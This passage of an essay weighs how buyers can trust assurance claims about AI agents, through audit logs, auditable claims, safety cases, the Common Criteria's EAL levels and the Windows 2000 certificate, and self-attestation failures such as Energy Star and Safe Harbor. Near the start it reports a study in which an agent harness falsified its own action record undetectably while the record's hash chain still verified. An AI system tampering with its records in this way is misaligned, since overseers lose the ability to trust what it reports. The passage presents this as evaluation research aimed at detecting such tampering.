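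Signatures and hash chains show that nobody has changed the entries (integrity), but not that every action has an entry (completeness). They don't help with the third email, because it never had an entry. TRACE's hardware-signed records have the same limit.

Disproving a specific statement takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the statement is that an agent sends only emails covered by a grant, one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete log with no grant covering it are enough to disprove it.

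The proofs are short and depend heavily on the assumption that the records are independent. In the email example, the logs treated as independent come from the firm's own identity team and IT department. These teams don't run the agent, but they have the same chief executive as the people who do. A bank's record of refunds would be more convincing because the bank is outside the firm.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that current agents are far from meeting these conditions. In all sixteen agent frameworks they audited, only the harness (the software that runs the agent and calls its tools) wrote the record. They made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, and the record's hash chain still verified every time. Some records also had gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply without recording the reply or the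 rejection, which happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set.

Giving buyers the logs to read wouldn't solve this. Dai and colleagues had three people read each record, some altered and some not. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing the records with a separate log kept outside the harness worked far better. In the main test, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

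A developer that uses one of these frameworks unmodified therefore can't support even the claim "we log every action" without adding a second log. Delay is not a good reason to omit it, since Nian and colleagues measured a median of only 8.3 milliseconds to check each action in advance and write a tamper-evident record of it. But someone outside the developer's control has to run the second log, and it will contain customers' data.

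### A badge, rewritten

Suppose Corran Software advertises that "Corran Refunds is Certified Human-Supervised, Level 3", under a fictional scheme. It could instead make an auditable claim, such as the following one about a fictional customer called Halden Shoes.

| Element | Corran's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | R-2, version 5: before the agent issues a refund above €200, a signed-in employee must approve it in a record that names the order and the amount |
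| Actions and period | All 1,312 refunds above €200 that Corran Refunds 4.2 issued for Halden Shoes from 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Records and writers | Refunds: the payment provider's log. Approvals: the log of Halden's authorization server. A buyer's auditor can obtain both |
| Decision rule | One covered refund with no prior approval in a complete approval log contradicts the claim. Two complete logs with a match for every refund support it. Anything else is undecidable |
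| Not covered | Smaller refunds, other versions, and whether the employees read what they approved |

This statement takes about a hundred words, compared with seven for the badge, and covers only one requirement. If Level 3 had thirty requirements, the full set of statements would be about 3,000 words long, and Corran would have to revise it for every new version. The statement also describes what happened at Halden in November, while our furniture retailer wants to know what will happen in its own shop next year.

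A specific statement lets the retailer see where the protection stops. For example, the retailer might notice that a customer could get €600 without anyone's approval by asking for four refunds of €150, which nobody could have worked out from a "Level 3" badge.

Nian and colleagues also propose the Auditability Card, a short form on which a developer reports information such as which actions its system records and how it protects the log. A buyer could use the card to see which claims can be checked, but not whether they are true.

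### Safety cases

A safety case can at least address questions that no log can settle, such as whether a fraudster will talk the agent into a refund next month. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

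Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). Corran might claim that fraud will stay below 0.1% of refunds at the furniture retailer and offer its test results and Halden's losses as evidence. The argument would explain why those figures predict losses at a different shop. *Auditable claims* could supply some of the evidence.

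A safety case's main claim also needs limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim identify the system and model versions, tasks, tools and operating conditions, and that developers state which changes require a new check. A safety case that did all this would avoid most of the six ways to mislead, but it would be long. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its safety policy, a similar document, is more than a hundred pages long.

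A long safety argument can mislead as badly as a badge. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the manufacturers had spent four years on the aircraft's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Its conclusion was that the aircraft was safe, but 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

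Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wants them to be short, written in-house with help from the people who use the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety.

Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could make the same mistake, because developers' safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished system. Aerospace engineers build the safety argument from the start of the design, and test flights are only one part of it.

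A long document can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' published safety frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them.

### Short signals, comparisons and easy claims

Most buyers want something short. They won't read a hundred pages, and many won't read a five-row table. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that public commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what the companies did. This is a good reason to ask for records, but the index also gives companies letter grades, and those grades made the headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek had to explain that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

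Specific claims are also hard to compare. Corran's claim covers refunds above €200 for a month, while a competitor's might cover refunds above €500 for a year, and it isn't obvious which is better. Lee and colleagues see the same problem in safety cases, where two organisations can mean quite different things by a "robustness claim".

A more serious problem is that developers choose what to claim. "A person approved every refund above €10,000" is easy to support if the agent never issued a refund that large, because nothing could contradict it. Google's assessment had a similar weakness because Google had set the goals.

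Developers may also prefer subjects that are easy to check. According to a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that easily auditable risks got more attention than difficult and complex ones. Auditable claims could worsen this imbalance. For example, a developer could publish twenty supported claims about approvals and logs without mentioning fraud. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't check compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information".

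### A level as a fixed list of claims

A standard owner could deal with much of this by writing the claims itself. A level would then be a fixed list of auditable claims, with the same thresholds and the same kinds of records for every developer. An invented level for refund agents, "Refunds 1", might have four:

- A person approved every refund above €200, and the approval named the order and the amount.
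- No customer got more than €200 in a day without such an approval.
- The agent paid every refund to the account that had paid for the order.
- The agent's log and the payment provider's log list the same refunds.

The standard owner would also set a minimum, such as 1,000 refunds over three months, with at least 100 above €200, so that nobody could pass by doing nothing. A developer could announce the level only if all four claims were supported. If any claim were contradicted, the developer would lose the level. If any were undecidable, the developer would have to supply the missing record before announcing the level.

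Buyers would get a short name, and two products at the same level would have passed the same checks. The list would also help a standard owner decide when to let vendors claim a level, because the owner could wait until suitable records existed for every claim on the list.

Zhao and colleagues don't propose such levels, but they suggest that standards bodies ask for a named second writer for every class of consequential action. Without a second writer, most claims on the list would be undecidable.

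The list of claims would have to be fairly short. If an auditor could settle any one claim from the records 90% of the time, and gaps in the records occurred independently, the auditor could settle all four claims about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but all thirty claims on a longer list only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Gaps tend to occur together, since one lost log can affect several claims, so the figure for a long list would probably be higher. Even so, a standard owner that turned every requirement into an auditable claim might find that hardly anyone could announce that they had met the level.

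A short list has to leave things out, and "Refunds 1" leaves out resistance to fraud. Even if the standard owner required developers to print the four claims beside the name, a buyer who read only the name could still assume that somebody had tested the agent against fraudsters.

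## Whether buyers understand assurance levels: the record of the Common Criteria

A buyer who takes "Refunds 1" as proof against fraud is making an old mistake, and standards writers disagree about how common it is. Some think levels help buyers who have no time to read an evaluation report, because they can at least see that level four is higher than level two. Others expect buyers to mistake the level for a safety score and never read the report.

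Agent developers haven't been claiming assurance levels for long enough to show who is right. Makers of operating systems, firewalls and smart cards have claimed them since the late 1990s under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating IT product security.

### How an evaluation works

The National Security Agency (NSA) manages the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the Common Criteria scheme in the United States. By July 2025, 35 countries had joined the arrangement for recognising each other's certificates, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025). An evaluation usually has four steps.

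1. A government agency or a group of experts writes a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls.
2. The vendor writes a security target for its own product. This document identifies the version and configuration and lists the requirements the product should meet, which may come from one or more profiles.
3. The vendor hires a licensed laboratory to check the product against the security target.
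4. The national scheme reviews the laboratory's work, issues a certificate and adds the product to a public list.

The result traditionally includes an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria*, a magazine guide from the period, describes all seven levels. Each adds checks to those of the level below.

| Level | Official name | Main addition |
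|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test whether the security functions work as described |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Evaluators see an outline of the design and the vendor's own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Testing is more thorough, and the vendor must control how its developers work |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators read the detailed design and some of the code, and search for weaknesses themselves |
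| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Developers use specialised security engineering and describe the design in a structured notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The design is modular and layered, and evaluators search systematically for hidden channels |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Developers use mathematical proof to verify the design |

The level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked, and the profile specifies what they checked. Suppose there were two profiles for refund agents. "Back Office" is for agents that only trained employees use, and "Public Counter" is for agents that read letters from strangers, some of them fraudsters.

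| | EAL2 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Back Office | Some evidence that employees can't issue refunds beyond their authority | Better evidence of the same thing |
| Public Counter | Some evidence that the agent resists fraudsters | Better evidence of the same thing |

Our furniture retailer, whose agent will answer complaints from the public, should prefer Public Counter at EAL2 to Back Office at EAL4. If it sees only the numbers, it will choose Back Office because 4 is higher than 2.

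The separation isn't perfect, because evaluators at higher levels also try stronger attacks. A buyer who thinks an EAL4 product has faced a tougher test than an EAL2 product is therefore partly right, but the test covers only the functions in the security target.

Deeper checking can also improve a product if the vendor fixes what the evaluators find. But *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), a study for the US government by the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that vendors often reduced their claims instead, because this was an easier way to get a certificate than changing the product. A vendor that claimed conformance to a profile couldn't reduce its claims below the profile's requirements.

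### Windows 2000

The best-known dispute about a Common Criteria level began in October 2002, when Microsoft got a certificate for Windows 2000. Bekker (2002) reported in *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* that Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars to get it.

The laboratory, SAIC, ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were inadequate. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000*, dated 25 October 2002, confirmed that Windows 2000 met EAL4, with an additional requirement for fixing flaws systematically, and conformed to the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP).

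The NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) succeeded a set of requirements from 1985. The NSA wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get past the security, and stated that it was not for situations that require protection against determined, well-funded attackers. The NSA also assumed that administrators would be careful and honest, and that every system the computer communicated with would be under the same management and follow the same security rules. Connecting the computer to the internet violated that last assumption.

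The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on specified hardware. Redmond Channel Partner's guide lists several functions that the laboratory didn't evaluate, including email services, web applications, the firewall and Terminal Services, which lets people use a computer remotely.

Even the claim "conforms to CAPP" needed some interpretation. CAPP lists two ways to select entries from the security log, and Windows 2000 had only one of them. NIAP accepted this because NSA had meant the two as alternatives, but the format for writing profiles could not express "either/or". CAPP also requires a test of the underlying machine. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this didn't apply because the hardware was part of the evaluated product, and NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion". Both decisions seem reasonable, but they are in an appendix that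 few buyers would have read.

### The announcement

Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate on 29 October in a press release that gives the level, EAL4, and mentions "real-world scenarios" but never names the profile. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Gutmann, 2002), a message to a cryptography mailing list, quotes the sub-headline, which begins "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation". EAL4 is the fourth of seven levels, and Redmond Channel Partner's guide lists other operating systems that already had it. Microsoft could defend the wording because the sub-headline goes on to say "for the Broadest Set of Real-World Scenarios", and SAIC had evaluated features beyond CAPP, such as encrypted files and private network connections.

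In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published the same day, Mike Nash, its vice president for security, admitted that a certified product could still have vulnerabilities. He mentioned CAPP only as the profile that a competitor, Sun's Solaris, had met. Microsoft's white paper *Overview* does name CAPP as the profile for Windows 2000, but doesn't mention that the NSA wrote the profile for non-hostile users.

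Some press coverage shortened the claim further. eWeek's headline, *Windows 2000 Passes Security Test* (Galli, 2002), omitted both the level and the profile. Redmond Channel Partner was more careful, calling Windows 2000 "securable" but not secure.

In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm didn't make the certificate false, because CAPP was never meant for computers exposed to hostile strangers. But many buyers had such computers, and they could have read the whole press release without learning that CAPP didn't suit them.

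### Shapiro's criticism and Jarvis's reply

Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, received so many questions about the announcement that he wrote an essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He argued that a level without its profile "tells you absolutely nothing useful". In his example, a vendor could get EAL4 for software that very reliably paints the screen red, even if the buyer needs it painted black. He wanted people to name the profile too, as in "CAPP/EAL4", and he translated CAPP into plain advice: don't connect the computer to the internet, don't use email, and don't install anything unless you completely trust the developer.

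Shapiro also thought EAL4 itself was mostly paperwork. He compared it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the documents are there but never checks the numbers, and he said it didn't require evaluators to look at the software at all. He conceded that CAPP was the most complete profile available for operating systems and that Linux and similar systems were no better. He was also building a competing operating system, which he expected to reach EAL7.

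*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004), a blog post, replied that Shapiro was wrong about the software. At EAL4, evaluators must examine a sample of the code and keep sampling if they find cause for concern. They also run their own tests and check that the product resists attackers with limited abilities. Jarvis agreed that CAPP wasn't enough for a computer on the internet, but asked who had said it was, and hoped Microsoft hadn't. He thought the framework wasn't to blame if people compared products by level alone, because they could read the security target.

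Jarvis was right about the code, but his advice is hard for buyers to follow. The security target for Windows 2000 is 121 pages long, and its vocabulary confuses even specialists. A vendor could exceed the level in a profile, but Hughes (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a message in the same thread as Gutmann's, noticed that CAPP calls for EAL3 and asked why Microsoft was claiming EAL4. Shapiro (2002), in a message with the same title, agreed that this was a contradiction, although he correctly guessed that Microsoft had added requirements. If Shapiro could be confused about how the level and the profile fit together, a purchasing manager is unlikely to understand it.

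Shapiro also complained of "grade inflation" in the official wording. For example, he advised readers to take a "moderate" level of risk in the documents as "low". He thought the Common Criteria community exaggerated what the lower levels achieved because it worried that people would otherwise find assurance impossibly difficult.

### What buyers did with the certificates

Larsen and colleagues provide the best evidence of how buyers used Common Criteria results. They interviewed 45 people, including government buyers, vendors, laboratory staff and policymakers.

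| Opinion | Interviewees who expressed it |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results takes in-depth knowledge that few people have | 31 |
| A general understanding should be enough to read the results | 18 |
| Common Criteria terms, and the idea of assurance, are not well understood | 15 |
| For most Defense Department buyers, having a certificate is what matters, whatever the protection | 7 |
| Consumers don't need to know about evaluations | 4 |

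Larsen and colleagues interviewed at least three people from each group with a stake in the scheme, but their aim was to identify the issues rather than measure how common each opinion was. They didn't ask everyone the same questions, so the 14 people who didn't express the first opinion may still have agreed with it. Some interviewees were also describing other people's behaviour rather than their own. Still, people in every group, from the laboratories to the intelligence agencies, thought the terms and the idea of assurance were not well understood.

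Larsen and colleagues found that many Defense Department buyers used the certificate as a "check box". These buyers may have ignored the assurance level altogether rather than misread it as a safety score, a possibility that neither side of the dispute considers. Government policy encouraged this habit by requiring evaluated products for national security systems, a rule buyers could satisfy without understanding the evaluation.

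### What the schemes changed

NIAP gradually stopped using levels. Its notices from 2007 and 2008 show that it accepted only products that met a US government profile or reached at least EAL4 (NIAP, 2008). *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a guide by the vendor Black Box, says that NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013 and that this reduced confusion among buyers. NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* also notes that NIAP has switched to a profile-based programme.

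The new rule is exact conformance, which CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021) defines for the international scheme. The vendor may take the requirements in its security target only from the profile, and can't change them or add its own. Profiles can still allow some variation:

- Some requirements are optional for every vendor.
- Others are compulsory only if the product has a certain feature, such as remote administration.
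- Others follow from a choice elsewhere in the profile. For example, a vendor that chooses a particular encryption protocol must meet the requirements for it.

If two firewalls exactly conform to the same version of a profile, a buyer knows they were evaluated against the same core requirements and to the same depth. A buyer of Windows 2000 would have had to work out what Microsoft had added to CAPP.

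The countries that recognise each other's certificates revised their arrangement in 2014. They had recognised evaluations up to EAL4, but now do so only up to EAL2 unless the product conforms to a collaborative profile, which experts from several countries write together. Those profiles may include checks from levels up to EAL4.

In its report on Windows 2000, NIAP stated that it neither endorsed nor warranted the product. The arrangement's model certificate includes the same disclaimers and covers only the evaluated version and configuration. A vendor that cites a certificate to advertise "government-approved security" therefore contradicts that certificate's terms.

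American agencies must choose products for national security systems from NIAP's list of compliant products, and NIAP adds a product only after certifying it. This is sensible because some products under evaluation may never get a certificate, as Larsen and colleagues warn. In 2002, though, Redmond Channel Partner's table of certified operating systems also listed Apple's Mac OS X as "submitted" and mentioned plans to submit Linux. Someone skimming the table might have thought both were nearly certified.

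### The European scheme

The EU has kept levels but given them names. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three, each tied to a kind of attacker.

| Level | What it should protect against | May the maker assess its own product? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known, basic risks | Yes, if the scheme allows it |
| Substantial | Attackers with limited skills and resources | No |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | No |

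The EU's version of the Common Criteria, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It offers only the "substantial" and "high" assurance levels, so self-assessment is impossible. By contrast, the rules of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let developers attest to even the highest level themselves.

These names are more informative than "EAL4" in one way, because "high" refers to the attacker a product should withstand. But a buyer still can't tell from them which functions the evaluators attacked. A vendor may put an EUCC label on its product with the level, a number for how deeply the evaluators searched for weaknesses, the certificate's identification and a QR code. The label doesn't have to show the profile, so the buyer has to scan the code and look for it.

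### A VPN with a certificate for something else

The American scheme avoids the misleading number, but buyers can still mistake what a certificate covers. In February 2024, NIAP certified Ivanti Connect Secure, which Ivanti sells as a VPN. A VPN lets employees reach their company's network through an encrypted connection. Ivanti had chosen the profile for network devices, not the one for VPNs. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the certificate was therefore not based on testing the product's core feature.

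The public list gave the profile's abbreviated name but didn't show which features the laboratory had left untested. NIAP officials said users should read the profile documentation, much as Jarvis had said twenty years earlier. But the Inspector General pointed out that some users might not know they needed to.

By then, attackers were exploiting flaws in the product. Ivanti had disclosed the first two on 10 January, and it disclosed a fifth on 8 February, two days after the laboratory began rechecking the earlier ones. NIAP officials said they didn't know about the fifth when they issued the certificate on 23 February. In March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA revealed that attackers had used Ivanti flaws to break into two of its own systems. Nobody has shown that testing against the VPN profile would have found these flaws, but it would at least have given buyers a certificate covering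 the feature they were using.

Ivanti was unusual, since more than 97% of the products listed as VPNs had been evaluated against a VPN profile as well as at least one other. Since February 2025, NIAP has required the profile to cover a product's core functionality, which it describes as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed" (quoted in *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, a blog post by the testing laboratory atsec). NIAP also promised the Inspector General that by February 2026 its website would list each product's tested and untested features.

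A number can mislead readers even when evaluations don't use levels. The paperwork for some evaluations against collaborative profiles describes the checks as "EAL 1" followed by a code. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, documentation from the software company Keyfactor, warns that readers may take this for a low grade when it is exactly what the profile requires.

### What the changes cost

Evaluations were already slow and expensive before NIAP dropped levels, and small businesses in particular complained. Of the people Larsen and colleagues interviewed, fourteen thought evaluations cost too much and three found the cost acceptable, while nine thought they took too long and three found the time acceptable.

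The new approach causes a different delay, because a vendor can't get an exact-conformance certificate until somebody has written a suitable profile. In 2006, some interviewees already found profiles slow to appear, and five said that badly designed and unstable profiles had made people reluctant to use them. This would be a serious problem for agents, since new kinds of agents appear much faster than committees usually write requirements.

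Vendors also lose a way to show they have exceeded the minimum. Under exact conformance, a company that has mathematically verified its design can't add that to its NIAP evaluation. It could get an EAL6 certificate in another country, but under the 2014 arrangement the other members need only recognise it up to EAL2, unless a collaborative profile covers the product. In 2006, six of the interviewees wanted recognition to extend to EAL7, but the 2014 arrangement narrowed it.

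Even before these changes, US demand for high levels was low. In 2002, US commercial laboratories evaluated only up to EAL4, and Shapiro said NSA hadn't published guidance for higher levels because nobody was asking for it. European smart-card makers still get certificates above EAL4, and their customers, such as banks and passport offices, are experts who know which profile they need. So levels may work well where buyers already understand them.

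### Experiments with security labels

The Common Criteria record consists mostly of one famous case and a set of interviews, and neither can show how many buyers misread an assurance level. Researchers have run experiments with labels on connected home devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, and the results are more encouraging about labels than Shapiro's essay suggests.

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), Johnson, Blythe and colleagues asked people to choose between devices that differed in label, features and price. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium features. Judging by participants' written comments, the researchers thought the labels had not created a false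 sense of security.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) tested specific statements, such as whether the maker sells customers' data, on 1,371 people recruited online. Participants generally recognised which statements signalled higher risk, which is evidence that ordinary buyers can understand specific claims.

Chen, Shu and colleagues (2024) showed 518 buyers of connected devices one of three labels with different amounts of detail. People preferred the two more detailed labels and used them correctly. Teaching them what the QR code was for improved their understanding but had only a modest effect on whether they scanned it, which is a problem for any scheme that puts the profile behind a QR code.

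These experiments are limited evidence about assurance levels because they tested consumers buying gadgets, not companies buying software that can spend money. They also didn't compare a deep check of the wrong thing with a shallow check of the right thing, the choice Windows 2000's buyers faced.

### "Standard", "Advanced" and "Safety-Critical"

Agent standards mostly name their levels with words, which are probably riskier than numbers. A buyer who sees "EAL4" for the first time knows that it needs explaining, but "Standard" seems self-explanatory, and many people will read it as "good enough for normal use". ACGP's Standard level, for example, doesn't require encryption of stored data.

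A buyer can't tell how much of "Advanced", the top level in Microsoft's toolkit, is extra protection and how much is better evidence. "Safety-Critical" names a use, so a hospital would naturally take it to mean that the agent is suitable for hospitals, much as a reader of "real-world scenarios" might have thought Windows 2000 was ready for the internet. The AI Assurance Levels are closest to EALs because they grade the depth of an audit, and they carry the same risk that people will think a company at AAL-3 is safer than one at AAL-1.

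A standard owner could reduce these risks by requiring the profile and its main assumption to appear wherever the level does. The level "Standard" might become "Standard, for agents that only employees can instruct". The longer label still fits on one line, and the furniture retailer would see at once that it needs a different product.

### A study that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether people who buy agents for companies understand assurance levels. Each participant would choose between two agents for handling complaints from the public. Agent A would have had a fairly shallow check against a profile for dealing with strangers, and Agent B a deep check against a profile for trusted employees. The agents would have the same price and features, and every participant could open the full evaluation reports. Agent A is the better choice because nobody has tested Agent B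 against fraudsters.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

- no label
- the level alone ("Level 2" for Agent A and "Level 4" for Agent B)
- the level with the profile and its main assumption
- one plain sentence about what the evaluators tested, with no level

They would then count how many people in each group chose Agent B and how many opened a report. They would need about 150 people in each group, or 600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong choices from 40% to 25% at the 5% significance level. Recruiting that many purchasing managers would be expensive, but probably cheaper than a single AAL-2 audit.

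If the level alone led to more wrong choices than no label, the critics would be right about bare levels, and standard owners should stop allowing them in advertisements. If adding the profile cut errors to about the rate for the plain sentence, owners could keep their levels and require the profile as well. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with "Standard" and "Advanced" in place of the numbers, and with a company rule to buy only certified agents. If that rule made people stop reading the label, better labels wouldn't help much, and the company would need to name the right profile in the rule.

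## How often self-attested conformance has proved false

A label doesn't help a buyer, even one who reads it correctly, if the claim behind it is false. Supporters of self-attestation expect false claims to be rare because most companies won't risk their reputation on a lie that a customer or competitor could expose, while supporters of certification expect them to be common wherever nobody checks. Both sides cite examples, but people have checked a set of claims and counted the false ones in only a few cases.

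### A petrol-driven alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government label for energy-efficient products, run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy. In 2009, makers of most kinds of product could get the label by sending in their own efficiency figures.

*Energy Star Program* (2010) reports a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, then applied for the Energy Star label by submitting figures for 20 products that didn't exist. All four companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Officials approved 15 of the products, rejected two, and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

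One of the 15 was a petrol-powered clock radio the size of a small generator. Another was an air cleaner, but the photograph on the invented manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes. Officials questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on their list, but they accepted an email from the invented company confirming the figure. Real companies then wrote to two of the invented companies, asking to buy their products.

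Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected two of these, a light bulb and a fan, because the required outside body hadn't tested them. They approved the third after another reassuring email and never answered about the fourth. They rejected none of the 16 products that needed no outside check.

Officials told GAO that the legal warning on the application forms discouraged false figures. GAO pointed out that the warning cited the wrong part of the US Code and that some of the forms didn't include it.

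The agencies were already planning more independent testing, and they now moved quickly. In April 2010 they ended automatic approval and began asking for laboratory reports. Since January 2011, manufacturers have had to have their products tested by a recognised laboratory and approved by an independent certifier before using the label.

GAO made up the false claims in the alarm clock case, which people often cite as proof that self-attested claims are false. The investigation showed that officials would probably have approved a dishonest manufacturer's application, but it did not establish how many real manufacturers were lying.

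### What the real products did

Four months earlier, the EPA's own inspector general had published an answer to that question. *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) covered 60 labelled models (20 DVD and audio products, 20 computer monitors and 20 printers). The inspectors bought two of each, and NIST tested all 120 units. 118 met the standard, most of them comfortably. The two that failed were the same model of printer, which took too long to enter sleep mode.

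This is the best result for self-attestation that anyone in this dispute can cite, and official checks were too few to explain it. By the end of 2006, the EPA had tested only 160 models, while about 44,000 had the label.

Competitors may be part of the explanation. American City & County's *EPA, DOE announce new steps to strengthen Energy Star* notes that manufacturers often test each other's products and can report suspected violations, and that a company caught breaking the rules loses the label. GAO reports that after competitors complained about how LG tested some of its refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from them.

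The standard was also easy to meet. The inspectors bought 30 units without the label, and 18 of them met it. Two unlabelled DVD products used less power on standby than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. A buyer who paid extra for the label in 2009 could therefore have gained nothing even though the claim was true. Printers had the lowest pass rate among unlabelled units (40%) and were the only category in which a labelled model failed. One failure is very little evidence, but it is consistent with claims being false more often when the standard is hard to meet.

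The sample probably under-represented obscure brands, which have less reputation to lose, because the inspectors chose models available from major retailers. Even if they had chosen at random, one failure in 60 models would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

### Safe Harbor

Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed seven privacy principles. They renewed the certification every year, and the department kept a public list.

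Connolly (2008) checked every entry on the Safe Harbor list in *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the consultancy Galexia. He checked some basics, such as whether each company had a privacy policy that people could read, but only one of the seven principles. That principle required companies to give consumers an independent and affordable way to settle disputes.

| Check | Organisations left |
|---|---|
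| On the list on 17 October 2008 | 1,597 |
| Current members, without duplicates and irrelevant entries | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy works and mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy gives details of a dispute service | 646 |
| An ordinary person could afford that service | 539 |
| Policy is public, memberships are real, and no misleading seals or claims | 348 |

Only 31% of current members passed. Connolly failed 107 companies for choosing arbitrators he considered too expensive, and it's hard to disagree, since one of the two services cost at least $1,430 per case. He failed another 151 because people had to ask for the privacy policy or log in to read it, which seems more forgivable. Even if all 258 had passed, 45% of members would still have failed on this one principle out of seven. The European Commission's 2004 review, which Connolly quotes, found that fewer than half of the organisations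 it examined had published policies reflecting all seven.

Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members. More than half of these claims had been out of date for over a year, and the oldest dated from 2003. Another 24 organisations said the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them, although they had certified themselves. Some made their own seals. The survey company SurveyGizmo, which wasn't a member, offered its customers Safe Harbor badges to put in their surveys.

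Anyone could have caught the 206 false claims by comparing the companies' websites with a public list. The US Federal Trade Commission brought six cases in 2009, all against small companies, and imposed no real sanctions. By September 2013 the number of false claims had risen to 427, according to *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013). Membership had also grown, so about one claim in seven was still false. Connolly had given the authorities his lists of offenders, with little effect.

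Enforcement picked up afterwards. FTC (2014) announced final orders against 14 companies, including BitTorrent and the Denver Broncos football team. Thirteen more settled in 2015. National Law Review's *Unlucky 13* (2015) reported allegations that seven of those had let their certification lapse and six had never had one. Even if a company had only forgotten to renew, its website still misled readers. Two months after those settlements, the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement, mainly because of American surveillance.

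The share of members with a public privacy policy had risen to more than 90% by 2013, but over 30% still failed to give details of a dispute service.

### Defence suppliers that graded themselves

American defence suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. They score themselves, starting with 110 points and losing one, three or five for each requirement they haven't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns these scores a confidence level of "Low", solely because the suppliers produce them.

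MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it the correct score was −142. Security doesn't normally get 246 points worse in eighteen months, and the company later admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the requirements at any point since 2018. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the outside audit found 78% of the required measures missing.

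MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's system for another eleven months and corrected it in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The Department of Justice announced the settlement in 2025 in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The whistleblower who had sued on the government's behalf received $851,000 of the settlement.

The government had long suspected that scores like this weren't unusual. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 so that outside assessors would check suppliers holding the more sensitive information. The first phase, which began in November 2025, still relied on self-assessment. The second phase would have brought in the outside assessors from 10 November 2026.

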